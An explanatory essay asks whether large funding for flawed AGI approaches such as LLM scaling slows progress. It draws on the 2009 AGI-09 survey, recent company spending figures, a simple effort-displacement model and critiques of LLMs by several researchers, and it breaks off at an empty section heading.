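# Does more money for AGI research do net harm when it funds flawed approaches?

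## The question and what AGI researchers said in 2009

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as spotting fraud or playing a game. Researchers have tried many approaches to AGI. An approach here is a family of methods for building AI that share core assumptions; some writers say "paradigm" or "architecture" instead. In one approach, people write down facts and rules of logic by hand. Another breeds programs by a kind of artificial selection. A third trains neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure sets these values from examples.

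Most of the money now goes to large language models (LLMs), a type of neural network. A developer trains an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. One way to improve an LLM is scaling, which means keeping the basic method and adding computing power, data and parameters. Scaling is expensive, so people who argue about whether LLMs can lead to AGI soon end up arguing about money.

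Some AI researchers hold that large sums for AGI research can do net harm when they fund flawed approaches. An approach may be flawed because it cannot reach AGI, or because it could do so only at much greater cost or danger than an available alternative. In either case, the argument runs, the money draws people, computers and attention away from better approaches. Others reply that money spent on flawed approaches still pays for chips, tools, trained people and knowledge of what fails, so the field moves faster than it would have without the money.

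The dispute is older than LLMs. In 2009 a small group of AGI researchers considered what a huge increase in funding would do for their field. Most thought it would do little, and several thought it would slow the field down.

### The AGI-09 survey

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel conducted the survey in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for people working directly towards AGI. Ben Goertzel also ran an AGI project of his own. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, describes the highlights, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a journal paper, gives the full results. According to the journal paper, work on human-level AI was only a fraction of the AI field's efforts at the time.

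Twenty-one people took part. Eleven were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research at the time.

The organisers borrowed their method from climate science. Expert elicitation, as its users call it, is a way of getting specialists to state their uncertainty in numbers. Baum and colleagues adapted a questionnaire with which an earlier team had collected climate scientists' judgements about aerosols. They picked four milestones:

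- passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to pass for a human
- solving problems as well as a child in the third grade (about eight years old)
- doing science of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess of the year, along with other years for confidence levels from 10% to 90%. They did this first assuming funding stayed as it was, and also assuming $100 billion a year went into AGI research and development. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that some respondents saw $1 billion instead because of a printing error.

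The extra money would have far exceeded everything the field had ever received, but according to AI Impacts, it changed the predicted dates by only a few years. That is small compared with the respondents' uncertainty. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, a spread of 55 years.

Goertzel and colleagues report that several respondents expected a flood of money to delay AGI, because researchers would turn their attention from research to income and paperwork. With any large grant, someone has to write the proposal, hire the staff and account for the spending, and it is often the person whose ideas won the grant.

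Another respondent thought that massive funding makes a field more corrupt and, over the long term, more oppressive towards dissenting views. Whoever controls a large budget helps decide who gets hired and which ideas are taken seriously, so a researcher with a rival idea has less room than when the field had little money.

Many respondents feared that funders would allocate the money poorly. Several noted that well-funded efforts guided by a single paradigm had failed before, citing Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Several would have preferred modest funding for a variety of groups.

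Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than more money, and that a few dedicated and capable researchers could make them on small budgets. One respondent thought that AGI would depend on tools that people build with earlier tools, so even a crash programme (a very large, fast, centrally directed effort like the Manhattan Project) would have to wait for each generation of tools to mature.

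### How far to trust the answers

With only 21 people in the sample, each respondent counts for nearly 5%. When Goertzel and colleagues write that "several" expected a slowdown, they may mean four people or six, and only one person made the remark about corruption. The comments are better read as a list of mechanisms that informed people found plausible than as a measure of how common each opinion was.

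AI Impacts argues that they were also probably highly selected for optimism about when human-level AI would arrive, since they were attending an AGI conference. A 2006 poll, which Goertzel and colleagues themselves cite, shows how much the choice of sample matters. It surveyed academic AI researchers at another conference, most of whom did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

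This selection probably affected the funding answers too, though nobody has measured by how much. Someone who expected a few gifted people to produce AGI within a few decades anyway would think money could save little time. Someone who expected long, expensive engineering work might have thought $100 billion a year would shorten it considerably. If so, the sample leans towards finding money unimportant.

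The misprint biases the result in the same direction. Respondents who read $1 billion instead of $100 billion would naturally have predicted a smaller change. If their answers were included in the overall result, it understates the change the group would have predicted for $100 billion. The worry about corruption, however, makes far more sense at $100 billion.

Goertzel and colleagues argue for taking the scepticism seriously because the respondents would have benefited most from increased funding, so in doubting its value they were speaking against their own interest and were very likely sincere. The argument has some merit, but it holds only if the respondents would have received the money. Their field was small, and $100 billion a year would have brought in many newcomers, including large companies and established professors. The people at AGI-09 might well have ended up with a small share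 of the budget and a much smaller share of the influence. The belief that progress depends on a few dedicated researchers is also comforting to people who count themselves among those few. The respondents could still have been sincere, but for these reasons their sincerity is weak evidence that they were right.

Ben Goertzel, one of the survey's organisers, held a different view of money for his own project. In an October 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, he described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress on his AGI design, and added that massively more funding would probably speed it up further. The two positions are compatible. A researcher can think that money for the right approach speeds AGI but money for the field at large does not, because he expects most of it to go to the wrong approaches. The dispute then depends on which approach is right,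 and every researcher has a preferred one.

James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled participants at a later conference in the series, and 60 people replied. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* lists only two questions, on when AGI would appear and whether it would benefit humankind, so the poll did not test the finding about funding.

### Four claims that people run together

The complaint that AI money is going to the wrong place is now common in the press. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, into a dead end, reports a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, and quotes a remark that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced". Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Wasted?*, covers the same survey and raises the possibility that companies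 are squandering billions. The researchers were answering a question about an approach, though, and it takes further steps to get from there to a conclusion about money. "Misplaced" could mean at least four things:

1. **The money is wasted.** It brings AGI no closer. The baseline here is a world without the extra money, and the claim is that AGI would arrive at about the same time in that world.
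2. **The money would do more good elsewhere.** The baseline is a world in which somebody spends the same sum better, whether on another approach to AGI or on something else entirely.
3. **The money slows progress.** The baseline is again a world without the extra money, and the claim is that AGI would arrive sooner in that world.
4. **The money harms society.** This can use either baseline, and the person making the claim has to say which. It also needs some standard of harm besides the date at which AGI arrives.

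An invented example shows the difference between money that does less good than it could, money that is wasted, and money that slows progress. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2060 without added money. Funders then put a large sum into a single approach, and AGI arrives in 2055. If they had divided the same sum well, it would have arrived in 2045. The money brought AGI forward by five years, when it could have brought it forward by fifteen. It would have been wasted if AGI had still arrived in about 2060, and it would have slowed progress if AGI had arrived later than that, say in 2065.

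The claim that money slows progress is much stronger than the claim that it could have been better spent, so evidence for the weaker claim isn't enough to establish the stronger one. The stronger claim does imply the weaker one, because if the money delayed AGI, anyone who wanted AGI sooner would have done better not to spend it.

Whether money speeds up AGI is a separate question from whether it does social harm. Money could speed up AGI and still do harm, for instance if investors lose their savings when a boom collapses, or if AGI arrives before anybody knows how to make it safe. It could also slow AGI down and do good, in the view of someone who thinks more time would make AGI safer. Most of the people at AGI-09 were trying to build AGI and would have seen a delay as a loss, but whether a delay is bad is a value judgement that can't be drawn from the dates.

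The reasons that respondents gave in 2009 support different claims on this list. If breakthroughs come from a few people who need little money, or if tools take their own time to mature, then $100 billion a year is mostly wasted, but neither reason implies that the money would delay AGI. Poor targeting supports the claim that the money would do more good elsewhere, and perhaps the claim of waste. Only the remarks about administration and dissent describe ways that money could leave the field worse off than it would be without it, because its best people could lose working hours and the field could become less tolerant of rival ideas. The overall result, a change of a few years, fits waste or a modest benefit better than serious harm.

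### The hypothetical sum and actual spending

The $100 billion a year in the 2009 thought experiment would be roughly $150 billion at 2026 prices. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend more than that in a single quarter. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), their capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and computers, was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. His growth rates imply that they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $250 billion in all of 2024. Their forecasts for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, and he thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

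That total is not directly comparable with the survey's figure, because the survey specified research and development, and capital expenditure is mostly something else. Some of it has no special connection with AI. Amazon's cloud computing business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. Google put the vast majority of its $51.4 billion into technical infrastructure for AI. About 65% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Much of this capacity exists to serve customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, as saying that demand still exceeded supply, in the same week that the company forecast about $170 billion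 of capital spending for the year. A server that is answering a customer's question is not doing AGI research, though the same machine might later help to train a new model.

The accounts of the companies that build the models come closer to measuring the kind of spending the survey was about. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports, from audited documents, that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. That was more than half of its $34 billion in total costs, a figure the Financial Times also reported, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Much of the research and development money bought computing. It included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. That left about $8.6 billion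 for all other research and development, including the researchers.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is smaller but growing faster. Its operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters reporting that Dina (2026) summarises in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.74 billion on research and development, which the trade magazine R&D World compares favourably with the research budgets of several of the largest drug companies. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Sacra, which compiles data on technology companies, cautions that this covers more than serving customers' requests, so the figure mixes research with the running of the business.

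The two companies together spent at most about $32 billion on research in 2025, a generous estimate that counts all of Anthropic's operating expenses as research. That is about a third of the survey's $100 billion a year, or about a fifth after adjusting for inflation. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would add a good deal. Whether the whole industry has reached $100 billion a year for research alone depends on how one divides the cost of computers used both for research and for serving customers. The world passed the survey's figure years ago on the broad count, but may only now be reaching it on the narrow one.

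Commitments for later years are even larger, but they cover long periods and are not comparable with annual figures. Anthropic's draft prospectus in September 2026 listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade. Dina reports that the company could not cancel about 80% of it, or would have to pay regardless of usage. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November an amended filing put the company's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion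 and $63 billion before fees, more than half of the survey's hypothetical annual budget.

Today's spending also differs from the survey's hypothetical $100 billion a year in where it comes from, which matters for the baselines. The survey's money was to arrive from outside, as if from a government or a rich patron, who could have given it to a different approach or kept it. Much of today's money comes from companies that expect to recover it from customers, and some customers are already paying. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion. If investors lost faith in LLMs, there is no particular reason to think they would put the same hundreds of billions into a rival approach to AGI. The money might go into warehouses or back to shareholders. A critic who claims that the money would do more good elsewhere therefore has to name somebody who could actually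 move it. A critic who claims only that it slows progress doesn't have to do that, but does have to explain what the field would look like today if the money had never come.

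## When extra money would slow progress

Money can speed up research only if somebody can find a useful way to spend it. Some fields have many more useful ways to spend money than others, so the same sum might transform one field and barely change another. But extra money can leave a field worse off only if the field loses something as a result.

### Surface area and the runway

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the example of a solid iron cube, one metre on a side, to explain why it is hard to spend money well. About 150 people could lift the cube's weight, but only about ten fit around it, so the other 140 can't help. The guide calls this a problem of surface area.

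Levin and Maas (2020) borrow the term for AGI in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* and use it to mean how readily researchers can divide a problem into parts and work on many of them at once. When surface area is small, progress may depend on a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs that only a few people can make, and each has to wait for the one before. Hiring thousands of extra researchers then does little. Extra money does speed up progress when surface area is large, because people know what the sub-problems are and can work on them in parallel.

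Levin and Maas think that funding AGI research before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence would have made almost no difference, because nobody had formulated the problem properly. At the opposite extreme, scientists would have answered every question and people would only have to build the system. Between the two there may be a "runway", a period in which the theory is good enough for a massively funded engineering project to reach AGI within several years.

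Levin and Maas illustrate the danger of starting too early with a thought experiment. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Suppose the US government had instead spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics, starting in 1932. Levin and Maas think it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and nobody discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, until the end of 1938. An official with unlimited funds in 1932 could not have known that he needed plants to separate the isotopes of uranium.

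This is a good reason to expect waste, perhaps a great deal of it, when a problem has a small surface area, but it is no reason to expect a delay. Even if no sum could have produced a bomb by 1935, a large one might well have produced a bomb before 1945. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without realising it. If many more laboratories had been doing similar experiments, one of them might have noticed.

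### What the Manhattan Project bought

People who call for a crash programme to build AGI often cite the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, object that the hard science was over before that project began. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed very little more. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* also dates the essentials of the theory to about the summer of 1942.

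The Manhattan Project's budget fits this account. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes that most of the effort was engineering and construction. According to Wellerstein, the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced the plutonium and enriched uranium, used around 80% of the money, while Los Alamos, the centre of scientific research, used only 4%. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, far more than a purely theoretical problem could have occupied.

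Even so, the people in charge knew much less than the comparison with a runway suggests. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who sought President Roosevelt's approval for the expanded effort, guessed that it would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. Stine (2009) explains in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* that the project pursued both uranium and plutonium because no one knew which would be easier to produce. Pursuing both was feasible because there were only a few plausible routes and engineers knew how to start on each.

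Martin and Halina conclude that a crash programme is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown or still changing. They also point out that the atomic bomb had an unmistakable test of success, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. Both points seem right, but they too are reasons to expect waste rather than slower progress.

Stine's main comparison, with American energy research, shows how little total spending determines success. Between 1974 and 2008 the federal government spent $118 billion on energy technology research, in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion on the Apollo Moon programme and $22 billion on the Manhattan Project. Yet people generally regard the energy research as less successful. Stine attributes much of the difference to goals. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing were concrete aims, while energy research had several aims that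 sometimes conflicted. The comparison is imperfect because energy research also had a much lower peak share of GDP (0.1% against 0.4%). Its products also had to succeed commercially, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

### Signs of a runway

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI still needed more basic research, though a runway would come eventually. They took seriously the possibility that the field was already on one, because scaling existing methods might be enough. They also allowed that there might never be a runway, if a single cheap discovery turned existing technology into AGI. To help tell these cases apart, they proposed six signs that the surface area is growing:

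- Researchers can list sub-problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI.
- They can estimate how much performance they will gain from more computing, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money buys reliably, than on discoveries.
- Several teams can try different ways round an obstacle at the same time.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Companies and governments with inside knowledge start to behave as if vast sums had become useful.

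At the time, they took companies' behaviour as evidence against a runway. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have paid that much.

That evidence has since reversed. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the forecast capital spending of five large technology companies in 2026 at 2.4% of US GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, though some of the spending takes place abroad. Within the United States, businesses spent 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). The average for 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%, so the increase alone is about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

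The companies' spending doesn't show that AGI is on the runway. They have a reason to buy computers as long as customers pay for LLMs, whatever they believe about AGI. Critics also think the companies are backing the wrong approach, so it would be circular to use the amount they spend on it as evidence that the critics are wrong. Levin and Maas accept that funders can misjudge the runway, and give the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme of 1983 to 1993, as an example.

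Several of the other signs fit LLMs better than AGI. A developer can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, and can buy the machines to train it. Neither fact shows that the improvements lead to AGI. An approach can have a large surface area even if the problem of AGI has a small one. This probably affects where money goes, because somebody with $10 billion to spend needs an approach that can use that much, and fifty theorists who are still missing an idea can't, even if they are working on the right approach.

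### Diminishing returns

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI can save, relies on Amdahl's law, a rule engineers use for work that can only partly be divided. The part that must be done in sequence limits how much adding workers can speed up the job. If a fifth of the job is sequential, even unlimited workers can make it at most five times faster.

Economists who study research also allow for duplicated effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds on the standard model, in which the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for the economy as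 a whole, so twice the effort gives about 1.7 times the rate of progress, and ten times the effort gives about 5.6 times. The paper also predicts that extra researchers would eventually have almost nothing useful to do, because progress would have to wait for experiments that must run one after another.

Small experiments with AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks by themselves, show the same kind of inefficiency. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than a single laboratory, but they cost $279.60 in total, compared with $92.00 for the single one, and sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one agent on three of four tasks, with an average best score 21% higher on one of those three, but did no better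 on the fourth.

These models and experiments show diminishing returns, but in none of them does extra effort set the work back. Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also discusses, comes closer to describing a setback. Frederick Brooks proposed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the communication among them grows roughly with the square of their number. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. But this applies to people who join the same team, so a funder can largely avoid the problem by paying for separate teams.

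Separate teams can still harm each other by competing for the same people and machines. For example, a well-funded group can hire a rival's best researcher. The experiments with AI agents couldn't have detected this kind of harm, because the additional agents took nothing away from the original one.

### The condition for net harm

A simple model shows when such losses outweigh the gains. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real approach. Suppose that one approach will eventually reach AGI and that the others cannot. The model needs five quantities:

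- **R** is the useful effort that already goes into the approach that will work, in dollars a year.
- **M** is the new money that comes into the field each year.
- **s** is the share of M that reaches the approach that will work.
- **σ** is the spillover: the benefit to that approach, in dollars, from each new dollar spent elsewhere.
- **D** is the displacement: the effort that the approach loses because people, computing or attention go elsewhere. It cannot exceed R, because the approach cannot lose more than it has.

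The effort on the approach after the money arrives is then:

**new effort = R + sM + σ(1 − s)M − D**

The approach receives sM directly and gains σ(1 − s)M from the money spent on everything else. Progress slows only if D is greater than their sum.

An approach might have $100 million of useful effort a year when its field receives an extra $10 billion a year. If the approach gets 0.5% of the new money, or $50 million, its effort rises to $150 million, assuming no spillover and no displacement. But if the money spent elsewhere draws away all of the original $100 million, its effort falls to $50 million. The table gives the results for other values.

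| Share reaching the approach (s) | Spillover per dollar (σ) | Displacement (D) | New effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | $0 | $150 million |
| 0.5% | 0 | $50 million | $100 million |
| 0.5% | 0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | $100 million | $99.75 million |
| 1% | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2% | 0 | $100 million | $200 million |

With a spillover of 0.5%, each dollar spent on the wrong approaches helps the right one as much as half a cent spent on it directly. Since the wrong approaches receive nearly $10 billion, this almost makes up for total displacement. If the right approach receives at least 1% of the new money, even total displacement can't cause a slowdown, because the approach gains at least the $100 million it could lose.

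For other sums, a slowdown is possible only if s + σ(1 − s) is below the threshold R/M. If the new money equalled the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, an approach with $100 million of effort could not be slowed once it received a little over 0.5% of the new money. With the hypothetical $100 billion a year in the AGI-09 survey, the threshold would be 0.1%.

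The largest increase in funding need not do the most harm. Suppose the right approach starts with $100 million worth of effort a year, each new dollar draws away ten cents' worth until none is left, and the approach receives 0.5% of the new money, with no spillover. An extra $1 billion a year then does the most harm, because it is just enough to draw away all the original effort and gives the approach only $5 million. Larger increases can't draw away any more, but they give the approach $50 million at $10 billion and $100 million at $20 billion. Above $20 billion, the approach has more than it started with.

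That result depends on s staying the same as the total grows, and it may not. If the largest funders care only about one approach, each extra billion may bring the others almost nothing. A critic who accepts the whole model could still argue that extra money slows progress, but he would have to argue that the right approach gets a tiny share of today's money, that the money spent elsewhere hardly helps it, and that it has lost a good part of the effort it used to have. Showing that most of the money goes to a dead end isn't enough, since at least 98% of it does in every row of the table.

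Money that funds the right approach can also cause displacement. The AGI-09 respondents who worried about income and paperwork had this in mind. If a grant adds $1 million of work by new staff but takes up half of the best researcher's time, the gain counts toward sM and her lost work counts toward D.

### Adding time

The model so far covers effort in a single year, but the dispute is about when AGI arrives. Suppose success takes $2 billion of useful effort in total. At $100 million a year, that takes 20 years. Now suppose a boom in other approaches halves the effort to $50 million a year for ten years. At the end of the boom, researchers have done $500 million of the work and have $1.5 billion to go.

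If the boom leaves behind cheap computers and trained people, and effort rises to $300 million a year, the remaining work takes five years. AGI then arrives after 15 years, five years earlier than without the boom, even though the boom slowed the work for a decade. If funders instead lose interest in the whole field and effort falls to $25 million a year, the remaining work takes 60 years and AGI arrives after 70 years. At $150 million a year, the remaining work takes ten years and AGI arrives when it would have without the boom.

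A boom can also speed up progress at first and still delay AGI. Suppose it raises the effort to $150 million a year for ten years, and a collapse then cuts it to $25 million a year. Researchers finish $1.5 billion of the work during the boom, but the last $500 million takes another 20 years, so AGI arrives after 30 years instead of 20.

So we can't tell whether a boom delays AGI just by measuring how it affects other approaches while it lasts. The scenarios that end after 15 years and after 70 are identical for the first ten years, so an observer in the tenth year couldn't tell them apart. Any claim today that LLM spending has delayed AGI, or brought it closer, is partly a forecast of what people will do with the computers and the money after the boom.

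### What the model leaves out

The model treats progress as proportional to effort, which the research on duplication suggests is wrong. If progress instead scales with effort to the power λ = 3/4, halving the effort cuts the rate of progress to about 59% of what it was, and tripling it raises the rate to about 228%. The arrival times of 15 and 70 years become about 16 and 50, so the boom still brings AGI forward in one case and delays it in the other. The 1% threshold doesn't change, because it is only a comparison between two levels of effort.

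Differences in talent are harder to allow for. Tadepalli complains that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model above has the same defect. If an approach loses its ten best people and receives enough money to hire a hundred ordinary ones, the model may show a gain even though the approach has stalled. If a new dollar buys only half as much useful effort as an old one did, the safe share in the example doubles from 1% to 2%. If nobody can replace the people who left, no share is large enough to be safe.

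Progress also may not be proportional to funding. If an approach depends on one experiment that costs $60 million a year to run, a budget of $50 million would produce no breakthrough. But if a few dedicated researchers can make the breakthroughs cheaply, as many at AGI-09 thought, an approach could lose most of its money and progress almost as fast, provided those researchers stayed.

Extra money can also slow an approach by raising prices. If a boom doubles the cost of researchers and computers, an approach that had $100 million and gets $50 million more can buy only as much work as $75 million used to buy. It slows down even though its budget has grown and nobody has left. The model can include this as displacement, but someone who looked only at budgets would miss it.

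Finally, the model assumes that exactly one approach can reach AGI. A flawed approach might also get there, but at greater cost or danger, in which case AGI arrives when the faster of the two succeeds. For example, the better approach might have taken 20 years without a funding boom, but 40 after losing half its effort to the boom. If the boom gets the flawed approach to AGI in 30 years, it delays AGI by ten years. If the boom gets it there in 15, AGI arrives five years earlier. Working out s or D, or which of these cases applies, requires first deciding which approaches can reach AGI and how long each would take.

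## How well anyone can tell in advance that an approach is flawed

Calling an approach to AGI "flawed" can mean several things. Many critics of spending on LLMs believe LLMs will never reach AGI, and think this settles part of the question of whether the spending does net harm. But a critic who calls LLMs flawed may mean that they cannot reach AGI at any price, that they lack some necessary part, that they use far more data and computing than another approach would, or that nobody has a theory of why they should lead to AGI. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and some support the argument about harm much better than others.

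### What would establish each charge

To show that an approach cannot work, a critic needs a proof or something close to one. AI has a famous example. In the 1960s some researchers had high hopes for the perceptron, a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot compute certain functions. The usual illustration is a machine with two inputs that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the constant is b, it has to satisfy four conditions:

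- b ≤ 0 (both inputs are 0)
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the first input is 1)
- w₂ + b > 0 (only the second input is 1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both inputs are 1)

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so it is also above zero. That contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

No amount of money could have overcome the limit established by this proof, but the proof applies only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with two layers computes the function easily. Minsky and Papert knew that, but they suspected that adding layers would lead to nothing interesting. They had no proof of this, and they were wrong.

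Something similar has happened with LLMs. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer, the type of neural network inside an LLM, can compute in a single pass. But William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can compute much more when it can write out intermediate steps and read them back.

An approach is incomplete if it lacks a part that AGI needs. Good evidence of this would be an ability that stays missing as models grow, and better evidence would be a demonstration that some added component supplies it. Incompleteness is easier to establish, but it is a weak argument for net harm unless the missing part is nearly the whole problem. If AGI turns out to be an LLM plus something else, then money spent on LLMs paid for part of AGI. In the earlier model, this means that either the share of funding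 that reaches the right approach or the spillover is large, probably far above the 1% that ruled out a slowdown in the example.

Showing that an approach is inefficient requires comparing it with an available alternative that does the same job with fewer resources. The human brain proves that learning from less data is possible, but nobody knows how to build one. Efficiency also changes over time. In the report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year in image recognition and about sixfold a year for recent models. At threefold a year, an approach that needs a thousand times too much computing today would close that gap in a little over six years. Rival approaches might also improve, but only if somebody works on them.

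The complaint that LLMs have no theory to justify them is the easiest to establish, but it matters least. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824. The lack of a theory makes it just as hard to predict that an approach will fail as that it will succeed.

### The technical case against LLMs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras, made the most careful case about weak generalisation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill from intelligence. A developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so a high score at chess shows little about how a program would cope with an unfamiliar game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what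 it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this view, an LLM can look very capable on problems that resemble its training data and still fail on an easy problem of a new kind.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to how LLMs learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score better. An LLM first learns to imitate what people have written. Its parameters then normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry a lesson from one conversation to the next only if somebody stores it as text. Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such a system has no real goal and never gets feedback on whether its predictions about the world were right.

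Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, because LLMs learn from text, which is a form of human knowledge.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his preferred alternative, a system that learns an internal model of the world, largely from video, and uses it to predict the consequences of possible actions. The chapter on robots in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from one of the field's main scientific societies, argues that writers leave out common sense because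 they assume readers have it, and that watching video passively doesn't teach a system how to act. A robot can learn what causes what by trying things and seeing what happens, though the chapter accepts that a body is not strictly necessary for this.

LeCun has also argued that LLMs cannot produce long, correct answers. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of staying on course, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whether a model can detect and correct its mistakes, because errors it can correct are not irrecoverable.

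Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), among them that neural networks need too much data and transfer poorly to new situations. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, for example, while a child probably encounters fewer than 100 million words before the age of 13. But LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from text. If so, children may need less text partly because they get so much other data, and LeCun's point about how little text conveys weakens Marcus's complaint that neural networks need too much data.

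Most of this criticism is that LLMs are incomplete. Chollet would use neural networks to guide a search through possible programs, and Marcus would add symbols to neural networks. Sutton and LeCun are closer to calling LLMs a dead end, though both would build the replacement out of neural networks. The four also disagree about what should come next, so a funder who believed all of them about LLMs would still not know what to fund instead.

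### The AAAI survey

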